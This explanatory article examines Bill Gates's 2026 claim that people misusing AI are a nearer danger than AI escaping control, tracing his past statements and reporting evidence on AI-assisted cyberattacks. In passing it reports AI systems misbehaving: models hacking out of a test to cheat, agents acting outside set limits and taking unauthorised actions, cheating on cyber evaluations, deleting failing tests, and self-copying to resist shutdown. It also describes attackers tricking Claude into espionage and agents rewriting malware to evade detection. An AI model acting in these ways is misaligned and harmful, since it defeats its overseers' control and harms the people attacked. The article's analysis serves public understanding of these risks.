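# Bill Gates's October 2026 claim that people misusing AI are a more pressing danger than AI escaping control

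## What Gates told CNN on 11 October 2026

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told CNN on 11 October 2026 that the present danger from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from people who use it to do harm, and that the danger of AI "getting out of control" is years away. Researchers, companies and governments have long disagreed about which danger deserves more attention, and some people think both are exaggerated. *Misuse* is harm that people deliberately use AI to cause, as when a gang has an AI model write software that locks a hospital's records, then demands a ransom. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, who cannot readily stop or correct them. An example would be a system that copies itself to other machines when its operators try to shut it down, and keeps running there.

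Gates founded Microsoft with Paul Allen in 1975 and ran it for its first 25 years. He left its board in 2020 and now works mainly through the Gates Foundation, which spends heavily on vaccines and infectious disease. He is not an AI safety researcher, but he has seen the industry up close because Microsoft invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. For years he was optimistic about AI, but by late September 2026 he was calling it "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near", Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *'A billion deaths'* for Fortune.

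The interview aired on *State of the Union*, CNN's Sunday political interview programme. The host, Jake Tapper, asked about jobs as well as danger. The Sentinel's *Bill Gates Urges Society to Decide on AI Taxation* covers Gates's remarks on taxing AI and reserving some work for humans.

### "Years away"

The Express Tribune's *Bill Gates warns cyberattacks most imminent AI threat* (2026), a Reuters story that ran in Pakistan, has the fullest set of quotations on danger. "The real danger right now is not the AI's getting out of control," Gates said. He added, "We need to work on that", and described loss of control as "years away in terms of the big impact that might have".

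Gates qualified both statements. He limited the first to the present with "right now", and in the second he said the big impact was years away. That leaves room for AI systems already escaping their operators' control in small ways. In a *control incident*, an AI system takes actions that nobody authorised, but people can still stop it. Halfway through its story, The Express Tribune linked to an example, a report that the AI company Anthropic had disclosed a fake tip to the police. Gates did not deny in either statement that such incidents happen. He would be wrong if they grew into something large soon, though he did not specify how many years he meant or how large an impact.

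Gates also did not explain what stands in the way. An *AI agent* is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent asked to arrange a trip might search for flights, compare prices and fill in the booking form. Because an agent can act, its errors have wider effects than those of a chatbot that only answers questions. *Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, a programmer who wants working software might ask an agent to make it pass its tests, and the agent might get a clean result by deleting the tests that fail.

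That is misalignment without loss of control, since the programmer can notice the deletion and put the tests back. For control to fail, the system must also be able to keep people from correcting it. So by "years away" Gates may mean that for some years AI systems will not pursue anything seriously at odds with what people want, or that they will do so but be too weak or too closely watched to get away with it. Evidence of misaligned behaviour counts against the first forecast but not the second.

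### "Bad people" and missing safeguards

Gates said the more pressing danger was "bad people using AI", particularly AI "where you can take out all the safeguards". *Bill Gates Calls Unregulated AI Humanity’s 'Most Dangerous' Invention* (Charles, 2026) describes these people as criminals, but Gates's phrase is broader and also covers terrorist groups and hostile governments.

*Safeguards* are the training, filters and access rules meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. A safeguard has worked if, for example, a commercial chatbot refuses to write working code to break into a bank. Whether anyone can remove the safeguards depends on who holds the model. Many companies keep their models on their own computers and let customers send requests over the internet. The company can then filter and record requests and close accounts, and an attacker has to trick the model into helping.

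An *open-weight model*, such as Meta's Llama, is different because anyone can download, run and alter its parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Someone who has downloaded such a model can train it further on examples of compliance with harmful requests until it stops refusing. The developer will not see this happen and cannot switch the copy off. Gates complained that "you're allowed to take all those safeguards out", which describes open-weight models well but hardly applies to models that stay on a company's computers. By saying "allowed", he was also complaining about the law, since governments could withdraw that permission.

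Gates said the combination of bad people, no safeguards and the latest models would bring "a lot of negative surprises" over the next year, "primarily in the cyber area". He also wanted tighter restrictions against bioterrorism, The Express Tribune reports, but he expected cyberattacks to be the most dramatic problem people would see within the year.

The three conditions may not all hold at once. If the most capable models stay on their developers' computers, a person who wants one without safeguards must steal it, find a reliable way around the safeguards, or settle for an open-weight model that may be less capable. How bad the surprises are would then depend partly on how far open-weight models trail the most capable ones, which Gates did not estimate. His forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because he did not say how many attacks he expected or how large the losses would be, and cyberattacks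 surprise people in most years. He did, however, predict that cyberattacks would come first.

Sources disagree about which network interviewed Gates. The Express Tribune names ABC News. So does Gulf News' *Bill Gates warns of surge in AI-powered cyberattacks*, but it follows the same account so closely that it adds little independent confirmation. TMZ's *Bill Gates Warns A.I. Is Most Dangerous Technology Ever, Wants Trump Meeting* (2026) ran CNN's video and quotes Gates telling Tapper that AI is "the most dangerous technology humans ever invented". The same phrase appears in the supposed ABC interview. Gates could have spoken to both channels that Sunday and repeated himself, but an error in the wire copy seems more likely.

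### Cars, planes and medicines

Gates made that remark while arguing about who should police AI. President Donald Trump had argued that *self-governance*, in which AI companies set and enforce their own safety rules without binding law, was enough to keep the world safe. Gates rejected the idea that "the companies themselves are the only check that society has", and said it was clear that "we're not doing enough".

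Gates supported this by comparing AI with cars, planes and medicines. In TMZ's paraphrase, he asked why something more dangerous should go unregulated when governments regulate all three. This is a strong argument for some regulation if AI is more dangerous, but so far it has not been. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, far more than any count of deaths from AI. Gates must have meant the harm AI could do, so the comparison will not persuade people who doubt that potential.

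The comparison also gives less guidance on how to regulate AI than it seems to. Most car regulation deals with products that fail. An inspector checks the brakes, not what the driver plans to do with the car. But in the danger Gates put first, the product does exactly what its user wants. Planes and medicines are closer comparisons. Airports screen passengers because a hijacker can do harm with a working aircraft, and pharmacies ask for prescriptions because some drugs are dangerous to hand out freely even when made correctly. Both controls depend on a checkpoint between the product and the public. A company that serves a model from its own computers has such a checkpoint, but it loses it once it publishes the weights, and it cannot recall the copies as a carmaker recalls cars.

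Tapper also raised a warning about "doomerism" from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. TMZ paraphrases Gates as granting that fears of AI wiping out humanity can get overblown, but denying that this is a reason to hand the keys to technology companies and hope for the best. The concession is mild, since Gates could grant that some people overstate the danger and still think that others understate it. He also separated the question of whether AI will end the human species from the question of whether the law should constrain the firms that build it. A person may doubt the first and still want the second, because AI could do a great deal of harm short of extinction.

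### Sooner, likelier or worse

Calling misuse "the real danger" could mean that misuse will do serious harm *sooner* than loss of control, that it is *more likely* to do serious harm at all over whatever period one cares about, or that it would be *worse* if it happened. People easily mistake one of these claims for another, but none of them follows from the others.

Some invented figures show why. Suppose misuse has a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in each of the next two years, after which better defences end the risk. Suppose loss of control has no chance of causing one for five years, then a 2 per cent chance in each of the following fifteen years. Misuse is the earlier danger, but loss of control is more likely to cause at least one catastrophe over the twenty years. Its chance of doing so is about 26 per cent (1 − 0.98¹⁵), compared with just under 10 per cent (1 − 0.95²)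 for misuse.

Which danger arrives first does not settle which has the higher expected death toll, because that depends on the probability and severity of each. If a catastrophe from misuse would kill a million people and one from loss of control a billion, multiplying each toll by its probability gives roughly 100,000 expected deaths from misuse and 260 million from loss of control. Someone who thinks defences against misuse will never catch up, or that AI systems will be easy to correct, could choose figures that reverse the result.

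Gates's words plainly support the claim that misuse is the sooner danger, since he spoke of what is dangerous right now, of the next year, and of an impact that is years away. They support the claim that misuse is more likely only for the near term, where it follows almost trivially, because a danger that is already here is more likely to strike this year than one that is not. He did not say in this exchange which danger is more likely over twenty or fifty years, or that misuse would be worse. His mention of "the big impact" that loss of control might have fits poorly with the idea that he thinks it is the smaller danger. He spoke of a billion deaths when discussing the scale of misuse on NBC's *Meet the Press* in September, but a high estimate for one danger does not show how it compares with the other.

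Press reports of the interview vary in how accurately they convey that Gates was talking about timing. The Express Tribune's headline fairly summarizes his claim with "most imminent". In HuffPost's Greek edition, the headline of *Μπιλ Γκέιτς* (Τσαϊλάρη, 2026) kept "right now" but named cyberattacks instead of bad people. Gulf News first called misuse the more immediate threat and loss of control a longer-term concern, but then reported Gates as stressing that "the greatest danger" lies in misuse, a claim about size that does not appear in his quoted words.

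"More pressing" is harder to interpret, because how pressing a danger is depends on both when the harm will arrive and how long the remedy takes. Suppose a town floods every spring and also lies below a dam that will fail in eight years. The floods come sooner, but if a new dam takes eight years to build, the town has to start on it today. Gates's remark "We need to work on that" is compatible with a similar view of loss of control, but we can't tell from it how much work he had in mind, or whether he would give up any effort against misuse to do it.

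### Other ways for AI to do harm

AI poses risks beyond the two Gates described. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Rohin Shah and colleagues, was published in 2025 by the AI laboratory Google DeepMind. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) The paper divides the risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, which differ mostly in who, if anyone, intends harm or knows it will follow.

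In misuse, a user deliberately instructs an AI system to do something harmful that its developer did not intend, such as helping to attack a country's infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system itself knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent, for example by giving a persuasive answer that it has the information to recognise as false. This definition of misalignment is narrower than the everyday one, which covers any mismatch of aims, whether or not the system can tell that it is doing harm.

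*Mistakes* are harms that neither the user nor the system anticipated. Shah and colleagues give the example of an AI agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it has no information that the line needs maintenance. Much of the regulation of cars and planes deals with such failures, which is one more reason Gates's comparison fits misuse imperfectly. *Structural risks* arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, so that no change to a single person or system would have prevented the harm. For example, competing firms might each hand more decisions to AI because their rivals do, until none of them could take the decisions back without going out of business. This could happen without malice from anyone, and every system may be doing what its owner asked.

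Shah and colleagues sort risks by their source, so loss of control, which is an outcome, is not one of their four categories. The version that Gates called years away, with AI "getting out of control", belongs mainly under misalignment. But the firms that can no longer reverse their decisions have also lost control of something, even though no system acted against instructions.

The categories also overlap, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge. A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it copy its own weights out of the company that built it, which would be both misuse and misalignment. The defences are easier to tell apart. Shah and colleagues aim to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from people who would abuse them, which means restricting access, monitoring how customers use a model and protecting its weights from theft. For misalignment, they propose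 training the system to pursue what its developers intend, then monitoring and restricting it in case the training has failed. A company that releases a model's weights gives up most of these defences against misuse, which is the gap Gates was complaining about. It also can't monitor or restrict the copies, so anyone who runs one has to take over that part of the defence against misalignment.

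## How the claim fits what Gates said before and after

Gates had been ranking misuse above loss of control for more than three years when he spoke to Tapper. Over those years he came to think that the world has much less time to prepare. In August 2026 he described loss of control as already under way, which is hard to reconcile with "years away".

### 2023: neither grim nor rosy

In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Gates published *The Age of AI Has Begun* on his blog, Gates Notes. He wrote mostly about health and education, but he also raised both dangers, misuse first. BroBible reports his concern about "the threat posed by humans armed with AI", which he wanted governments to limit by working with the private sector. He then asked, in a passage quoted by The Jerusalem Post, whether a machine might "decide that humans are a threat", conclude that its interests differ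 from ours, or stop caring about us. Gates answered that it might, but that the problem was no more urgent than it had been before the advances of the previous few months.

The next day the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Gates told Reuters in April that he did not understand who could stop, whether every country would agree to stop, or why they should.

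In July he gave a better reason for opposing a pause. He said that criminals and people who wanted to use AI to design biological weapons would keep building tools during a pause, so the people defending against them had to keep building too. This makes sense if malicious people are the main worry, because a pause that only law-abiding people observe helps attackers. It is a weaker reply to someone who fears that nobody can control the AI systems, because then the law-abiding laboratories are also building something dangerous.

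Between those two statements, in May, Gates signed a one-sentence declaration from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The declaration called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't specify whether people or AI systems would cause the extinction, so Gates could sign it without taking a side on which danger is greater.

The July argument against a pause comes from his essay *The Risks of AI Are Real but Manageable*. Slashdot's *Bill Gates Calls AI's Risks 'Real But Manageable'* quotes his prediction that the future will be "not as grim as some people think or as rosy as others think". Gates set aside the question of whether AI could destroy humanity. He wrote that society would one day have to decide what to do about an AI that chose its own goals, perhaps in a decade or in a century, but that thinking about this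 should not come at the expense of nearer risks such as deepfakes, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Fortune (2023) overstated his position when it described him as "dismissing fears the technology could destroy humanity". He made nearly the same argument on CNN in 2026, except that he shortened the timescale to "years".

### From the control problem to the annual letter

Gates came closest to calling misuse the bigger danger in his December 2024 review of *The Coming Wave* by Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Microsoft. BroBible's *Bill Gates Identifies The 'Three Main Risks'* quotes his list: economic disruption; "the control problem", or the difficulty of keeping AI systems aligned with human values as they advance; and AI making bad actors more powerful. Gates wrote that the third risk leads to "the biggest challenge of our time: containment".

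Gates was describing which problem is hardest to solve, not which danger is largest. Containment is also the theme of Suleyman's book, so a reviewer would probably have discussed it at length anyway.

Gates's annual letter of January 2026 named two challenges: bad actors using AI and disruption to jobs. Business Today (2026) quotes him calling both "real risks that we need to do a better job managing" and adds that he proposed no specific policies. He warned that a small group could use open-source AI tools to design a biological weapon. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates says AI could be used as a bioterrorism weapon*, compares the possible result to the COVID pandemic.

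Loss of control was not one of the two. This is odd, because International Business Times reports that Gates wrote in the same letter that there is "no upper limit" on how intelligent AI will get and that progress will not level off before it passes human abilities. Someone who believes machines will become smarter than people might be expected to list the difficulty of controlling them.

### The August essay and the interviews around it

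Gates again raised loss of control as a risk on 26 August 2026, in an essay on his blog. *The choices we make about AI now are critical* (Gates, 2026) called for a plan to ensure that AI does more good than harm. *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* (Pringle, 2026) puts the essay at nearly 6,000 words and lists its three main risks: vanishing jobs, empowered criminals and stunted child development.

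The second risk is the relevant one here. In *Guest essay*, an abridged reprint, Gates's heading for it is that AI will empower people "(and perhaps AIs)" to do more harm, and he then writes almost entirely about people. Gates wrote that instructions for making weapons were online long before AI was widespread, but AI makes them easier to follow, so even criminals with little skill can attack individuals, companies and governments. A model that finds a software flaw for a company to fix can also help a criminal exploit it, and nobody has managed to separate the two abilities. He thought attackers were gaining new powers faster than defenders could fix their weaknesses.

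He also worried about people who already have power. Autonomous weapons would let governments kill without a human taking part in the decision, and AI would make it cheaper to watch and manipulate the public. His August account of harmful uses therefore also included what states might do to their own citizens, although the phrase "bad people" on CNN may bring hackers to mind.

Gates turns to AI systems that cause harm themselves only at the end of this discussion. He wrote that the power to harm people with AI will "eventually" not belong only to people and institutions, and that AI systems "already occasionally act in ways their designers didn't intend". KRDO, a Colorado television station, quotes his warning that more powerful models "could begin to act against our interests and we could lose control". Gates was describing small misbehaviour now and a possible loss of control later, for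 which he gave no date. As written, the August essay does not conflict with what he told CNN six weeks later.

His interviews are harder to reconcile with the claim. Gates told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that people in AI had long named points at which the industry would stop and think hard before going further. He listed five: AI that helps people make biological weapons, AI that helps them carry out cyberattacks, emotional dependence on machines, heavy job losses, and a loss of control over AI. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said.

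Gates singled out the lack of control as a surprise. In the fuller quotation on GeekWire's podcast page, he spoke of a "lack of control that I thought would be many years from now" and said that "we're seeing" it. In Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition*, he lists AI control among the risks "flashing either yellow or red" and says that, robots aside, "the bad stuff is imminent". In a New York Times interview, which The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted as *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), the reporter counts AI escaping its creators' control among the milestones that, in Gates's view, the industry had ignored. MIT Technology Review's headline, in which Gates says we have "passed" the danger thresholds, is a little stronger than "in the process of crossing".

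Pringle notes that Gates's essay gives no specific example of the lack of control he says we are seeing now, but she supplies one. In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Gates mentioned a different source to GeekWire, a podcast with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety group Redwood Research. Greenblatt had argued that developers understand less and less of what happens inside their systems as the systems improve, and that sufficiently advanced ones could end up working against them. Gates took from this that real experts were saying "maybe we won't be able to control these things". That is a forecast about future models, so it supports the claim about a present lack of control much less than the OpenAI incident does.

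### September: a billion deaths

A month later Gates was talking mostly about people again. "AI is certainly powerful enough to drive events that cause a billion deaths," he said on NBC's *Meet the Press* on 27 September. He added that there had never been a weapon as powerful as people with ill intent using the latest AI tools. Chen (2026) writes in *Bill Gates says it's 'completely irresponsible' for AI to not have safeguards* that Gates sees bad actors as "the more present danger", so he already ranked the two dangers as he did in October at least two weeks before the CNN interview.

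Osmonbekov goes slightly further and writes that, for Gates, the "imminent risk" from bad actors "outweighs" the longer-term risk of AI slipping out of human control. But "outweighs" is her word, so it isn't good evidence that Gates thinks misuse is the larger danger. The two words she quotes from him, "imminent risk," are about timing.

Her article also gives a reason, missing from the CNN interview, why Gates thinks a serious loss of control is years off. She reports him as saying that AI cannot yet seize computers and resist attempts to shut it down. So he seems to be counting on AI systems being too weak to escape, not on their being well behaved. The OpenAI models did break into another company's computers in July, so the ability to seize computers looks closer than he implied. They did not go on to resist being switched off, which would have been much more serious.

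Gates brought this up to explain why a *kill switch*, a way of shutting an AI system down in an emergency, would not be enough. A kill switch is meant for a system that has escaped its operators' control. It does little about a person secretly using a working system to plan an attack, because nobody knows to switch anything off. For such cases, Gates said, authorities need "insight and records of what's being done".

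Two days after *Meet the Press*, The New York Times published Gates's interview with its columnist Ezra Klein. *'The most dangerous thing'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his central claim: "We crossed the cyber threshold and we crossed the bio threshold early this year." On cyberattacks, Gates pointed to AI models that had found security bugs in code people had been checking for more than 20 years. He named the releases that led up to Anthropic's Mythos model. On biology, he said that only nation states used to be able to design a new pathogen, but small groups with the latest AI tools now can. Osmonbekov quotes him telling Klein that AI can already help a bioterrorist "kill hundreds of millions".

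His death tolls are best read as rough orders of magnitude. On Sunday he gave a figure of a billion deaths for events that AI might drive, and on Tuesday he gave hundreds of millions for a single bioterrorist. He didn't explain how he reached either figure in the remarks that Osmonbekov quotes. His statements about thresholds are more informative. In August he listed five and said the industry was in the process of crossing all of them. In September he said two had already been crossed, both of them about misuse.

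### Do August and October agree?

Most of what Gates said is consistent if he was describing different time horizons. If "lack of control" in August meant control incidents, such as a model breaking out of a test, and "the big impact" in October meant a failure that people cannot reverse, he could believe that small failures are happening now and the large one is years off. The essay already makes this distinction between systems that "occasionally" misbehave today and systems that "could begin" to act against us later.

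It seems more likely that Gates never believed a catastrophic loss of control was close, and spoke loosely in August, than that he came to think it more distant between August and October. The news in those weeks gave him little reason to change his mind. Osmonbekov reports that OpenAI paused training for the second time in under three months to investigate "rogue" behaviour, in which agents acted outside the limits that researchers had set. Anthropic had temporarily halted training of some unreleased models after one of its models, Claude Mythos 5, took unauthorised actions in a British government test. These companies did manage to stop and investigate, which fits "years away", but two halts would hardly make someone less worried about control.

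Gates's August and October statements still conflict in emphasis. In August he raised the alarm about loss of control, saying that he had expected it to be many years away but it was already here. In October he said that it was not the real danger at present. A listener would get only part of his view from either the August interviews, which suggest that control is failing now, or the CNN interview, which suggests that the problem can wait.

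The August remarks are also a reason to treat "years away" with some caution as a forecast. By his own account, Gates had expected the first signs of trouble much later than they came, and in 2023 he thought that ChatGPT had not made the problem more urgent. Both times he overestimated how much time there was. Two errors are limited evidence, and Gates may have learned from them, but they suggest that his "years" could be fewer than he thinks.

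### What changed and what did not

His view of the scale of AI has changed most. In July 2023, the technology news site Thurrott quoted him predicting that AI's effect on work would be as big as the introduction of the personal computer, but not as dramatic as the Industrial Revolution. By August 2026 he was telling The New York Times that the AI era is "utterly, absolutely, completely, totally different" from earlier upheavals. He had earlier called AI's risks manageable, but he told Axios that on the current course there was "a very high chance of a net negative outcome".

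He has also moved from favouring cooperation with companies to favouring legal requirements for them. Thurrott shows that in 2023 he already wanted a global body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. He returned to this idea in 2026, adding aviation rules and the ozone treaties as models. Business Today found no specific policies in his annual letter in January, but in August he told GeekWire that governments should require monitoring of any AI model capable of designing new molecules, since such a model could help someone engineer a disease. The rule would cover free models as well as commercial ones, and it would have to stop companies from copying a model elsewhere and removing the monitoring. In *My open letter to Congress about AI*, he also urged Congress to make AI its top priority.

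By September, Constantin reports, Gates had also proposed that open-source models could stay free and customisable but would have to run on platforms where governments can check that the safeguards are still in place. This would rule out private copies, which would change much of what "open" means. But Gates thinks safeguards can be too strict, and he complained to Klein that Anthropic had set the filters on two of its models too high, so that people asking about cancer ended up with a smaller model.

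Gates is more open to slowing AI down than he was in 2023. In the August essay he wrote that he would "likely support" a credible plan to slow AI advances globally, but that he did not think it would happen. In 2023 he had objected that it was unclear who would stop and whether every country would agree, and that he could not see why anyone should. His pessimism about a slowdown still reflects the first two objections, but he has dropped the third. His main argument for more time is that governments and workers could prepare for "social, political, and economic upheaval", so his openness to a slowdown is little evidence of how much he fears losing control of AI.

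Gates has returned to the danger of malicious people throughout. His attention to biological weapons fits his other work. He warned in a 2015 talk that the world was not ready for a fast-spreading disease, and later wrote a book on preventing pandemics. He therefore knows more about outbreaks than most technology executives. This background may also be why he finds an engineered plague easier to picture than an AI system that escapes control.

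### Why he spoke, and whether to listen

Gates gives two main reasons for speaking in 2026. The first is that AI improved far faster than he had expected. He told The New York Times that technology had truly stunned him three times: when he first saw a graphical interface in 1980, when OpenAI's leaders showed him what became ChatGPT in 2022, and when he looked closely at Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing software, in 2026. Programming is the subject he knows best, and he thought these systems were now "in a meaningful sense" better at it than he was. His assessment is useful evidence about the risk of cyberattacks, since finding and exploiting software flaws largely depends on understanding code. It is less relevant to biological weapons, because an attacker must also make and spread a pathogen.

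Second, he thinks the industry is hiding its fears. He said executives who understand the technology are "very worried" in private but keep quiet because speaking openly would hurt them while they try to raise "the next trillion dollars". He told GeekWire that the AI leaders he knows are worried, "basically everybody but Elon [Musk]". Outsiders cannot check what these people say in private, though Gates does have access to them.

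Gates exaggerates how alone he is in raising the alarm about AI. Tech Brew quotes him as being "in a state of shock that I'm sort of the first one" to call the situation insane. The New York Times described him as the latest in a string of prominent technologists to raise the alarm, and noted that many of his concerns echo those of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's co-founder. Gates evidently knew that others had spoken up, because in the same interview he complained that people were attacking "the person who's the most open about the downsides".

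A federal court found in 2000 that Microsoft had repeatedly abused its monopoly while Gates was in charge, and he concedes that this history and his wealth may make him a flawed messenger. Early in 2026, the release of emails belonging to the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein drew new attention to Gates's dealings with him. Gates withdrew from an AI conference in February and answered a House committee's questions for nearly six hours in June. GeekWire reports that nobody has accused him of wrongdoing in the case. He told Axios that the relationship was a "huge mistake" and could affect how much weight people give his views. His record matters more for his account of what executives tell him in private, because the public has only his word for it, than for whether AI can help a terrorist, which other people can test.

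The A.V. Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* (2026) quotes Gates as saying that his views "are not motivated by the potential to make money for myself". Microsoft, the source of his fortune, has put billions into OpenAI, and rules that burden open-source models would tend to help companies that sell access to closed ones. But Gates also wants to tax the use of AI, which would cost those companies money. It is hard to find a selfish motive that would explain both proposals.

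TechCentral.ie's *Bill Gates warns world unprepared for AI upheaval* (2026) expected resistance from the Trump administration and from people in Silicon Valley who blame "doomer" attitudes. Other critics agree with Gates about the problem but doubt his solutions. In its headline for a column by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, GeekWire wrote that Gates had "the right diagnosis but the wrong prescription".

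In *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, Mark Mills (2026) argues that those who "invent the future" generally fail to predict what comes of it. If so, people should discount Gates's prediction that loss of control is "years away" just as much as his warnings about job losses and a billion deaths.

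## The case for putting misuse first: cyberattacks

Cyberattacks make the strongest case for putting misuse first, because everything an attacker needs already exists. Criminals seeking money and governments seeking secrets can use models on sale today to carry out most of a break-in, and criminals were using stolen data for extortion long before AI could help. A catastrophic loss of control would require AI systems that can keep people from stopping them, which Gates thinks are years off. Someone deciding what to work on this year can point to actual victims of misuse, while the worst losses of control are still forecasts.

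### Less money, time and skill

To rob a company over the internet, an attacker has to find a weakness, break in, learn how an unfamiliar network is laid out, pick out the valuable data and turn it into money. Gangs used to need several people with different skills for this, and they could handle only a few victims at a time. An AI agent can do most of these jobs, and an attacker can run many agents at once.

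Attackers also need to know less when they use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Very often, criminals gave the model a general goal and left the details to it, without really understanding the systems they were stealing from.

Anthropic argues that AI cuts the cost of an attack but leaves the payoff roughly the same. For example, if a small firm has a one in ten chance of paying a $100,000 ransom, attacking it brings in $10,000 on average. If the attack takes $20,000 of skilled labour, a sensible criminal leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000, the firm becomes worth attacking, and so do thousands like it. The number of victims can then grow a great deal even if no single attack is worse than before.

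Speed matters because a defender has to notice an intruder before the intruder finishes. In one case Anthropic describes, an attacker went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Staff who read overnight alerts in the morning would have been too late to stop the attack.

*Uplift* is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with other tools. In these cases the uplift came mostly from AI doing work that people would otherwise have done. Anthropic says that the attacks used familiar methods, such as phishing and stolen passwords, and that none depended on a technique entirely new to defenders. Some of this crime, and the damage it did, would therefore have happened without AI.

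### What attackers have done so far

Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, which can see how people use its Claude models. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data and demand money for keeping it private. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Claude helped decide which data to take, studied the victims' finances to set the ransom, and wrote the ransom notes. Most demands were between $75,000 and $500,000. Anthropic thought that one person had matched the impact of a whole criminal team, though it did not estimate what percentage of the work the AI did.

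The following month, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign against about thirty technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to the report, the attackers tricked Claude into doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points per campaign.

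That percentage measures how much of the work the AI did, not how much the attack depended on it. People still chose the targets and built the system that directed Claude. The campaign succeeded in only a few cases, and Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as stolen secrets.

By 2026 much smaller groups were running campaigns on this scale. That spring, a single French-speaking activist used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. In one theft, the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The activist then built a site where anyone could search by name for people connected with a political movement. Although no money changed hands, the people listed on the site may have more to fear than a company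 that has to pay a ransom.

The same report covers suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for stealing data and threatening to leak it. One affiliate broke into a software supplier and, through it, took data from roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. Other affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records.

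A third operation, which Anthropic links to Russian state espionage, targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group was particularly interested in military drones. When security software began detecting its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the software no longer detected it. People chose each target. Anthropic warns against judging harm by how independently the AI acted, since people directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

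Anthropic is the only public source for much of this, and it says it picked its most notable cases, not typical ones. Microsoft provided some outside support in July 2026 by publishing its own account of a method the Russian-linked group had used to reach hotel guests.

These cases only partly fit Gates's account. He blamed "bad people" with the latest models and no safeguards, but these attackers used a commercial model that had safeguards, which weakens the claim that missing safeguards are the main problem. Anthropic also found no malicious hacking with its strongest models, Claude Fable and Mythos. Weaker models were enough for these attacks, which strengthens the claim that crime needs no further advance in AI. However, Anthropic can observe only its own models, and nobody is in a similar position to monitor people who run private copies of open-weight models. Attacks with those models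 could be common without appearing in a report like this.

Governments began to describe similar attacks in November 2026. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that attackers using AI agents broke into four of the five organisations in Switzerland's first confirmed cases. Three of the five run critical infrastructure, which in Switzerland includes electricity, drinking water and telecommunications. The attackers got into two of those three but caused no major disruption. Italy's national incident response team reported that week that AI agents had broken into a large number of systems within a few hours. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September.

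India's cyber agency, CERT-In, warned of direct financial losses. The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports that attackers had abused trusted business procedures to trigger unapproved payments. These warnings are useful partly because the agencies issuing them do not sell AI models.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported attacks between January 2023 and mid-November 2026 in which attackers are known or credibly suspected to have used AI. The yearly totals are 5, 27, 80 and 177. AI did no more than assist people in the 2024 cases, but it carried out attack work itself in 79 of the 2026 cases. The database relies on published reports, and investigators probably look for AI harder than they used to, so the totals may exaggerate the growth. Closer scrutiny less easily explains why AI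 now carries out attack work itself. However, only 57 of the 289 cases were reported by two or more independent publishers.

### How well the models can hack

Tests give a better idea of what the models could do than real attacks, which show only what criminals have tried and investigators have caught. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gives models self-contained problems in finding and exploiting security weaknesses, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then calculates each model's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

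In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave the institute's February estimate that the time horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a rate of almost sixfold growth in a year. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling every eight months, or slightly less than threefold growth in a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did much better than either trend predicted. On every attempt, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest problems, which AISI thought would take an expert at least eight hours, so the problems were too easy to measure its ability properly.

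AISI also builds simulated company networks for models to attack. One takes 32 steps to complete, and Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three. Mythos Preview also completed a second network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts.

These networks were small, nobody was defending them, and the models started with a foothold already inside, so the results don't show that a model could break into a well-run bank. AISI has said it will move on to networks with active monitoring and people who respond to attacks as they happen. AISI also reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, so some successes may not reflect the skill a problem was meant to test. But AISI limits how much text models can process in the timed problems, which it says understates what they can do.

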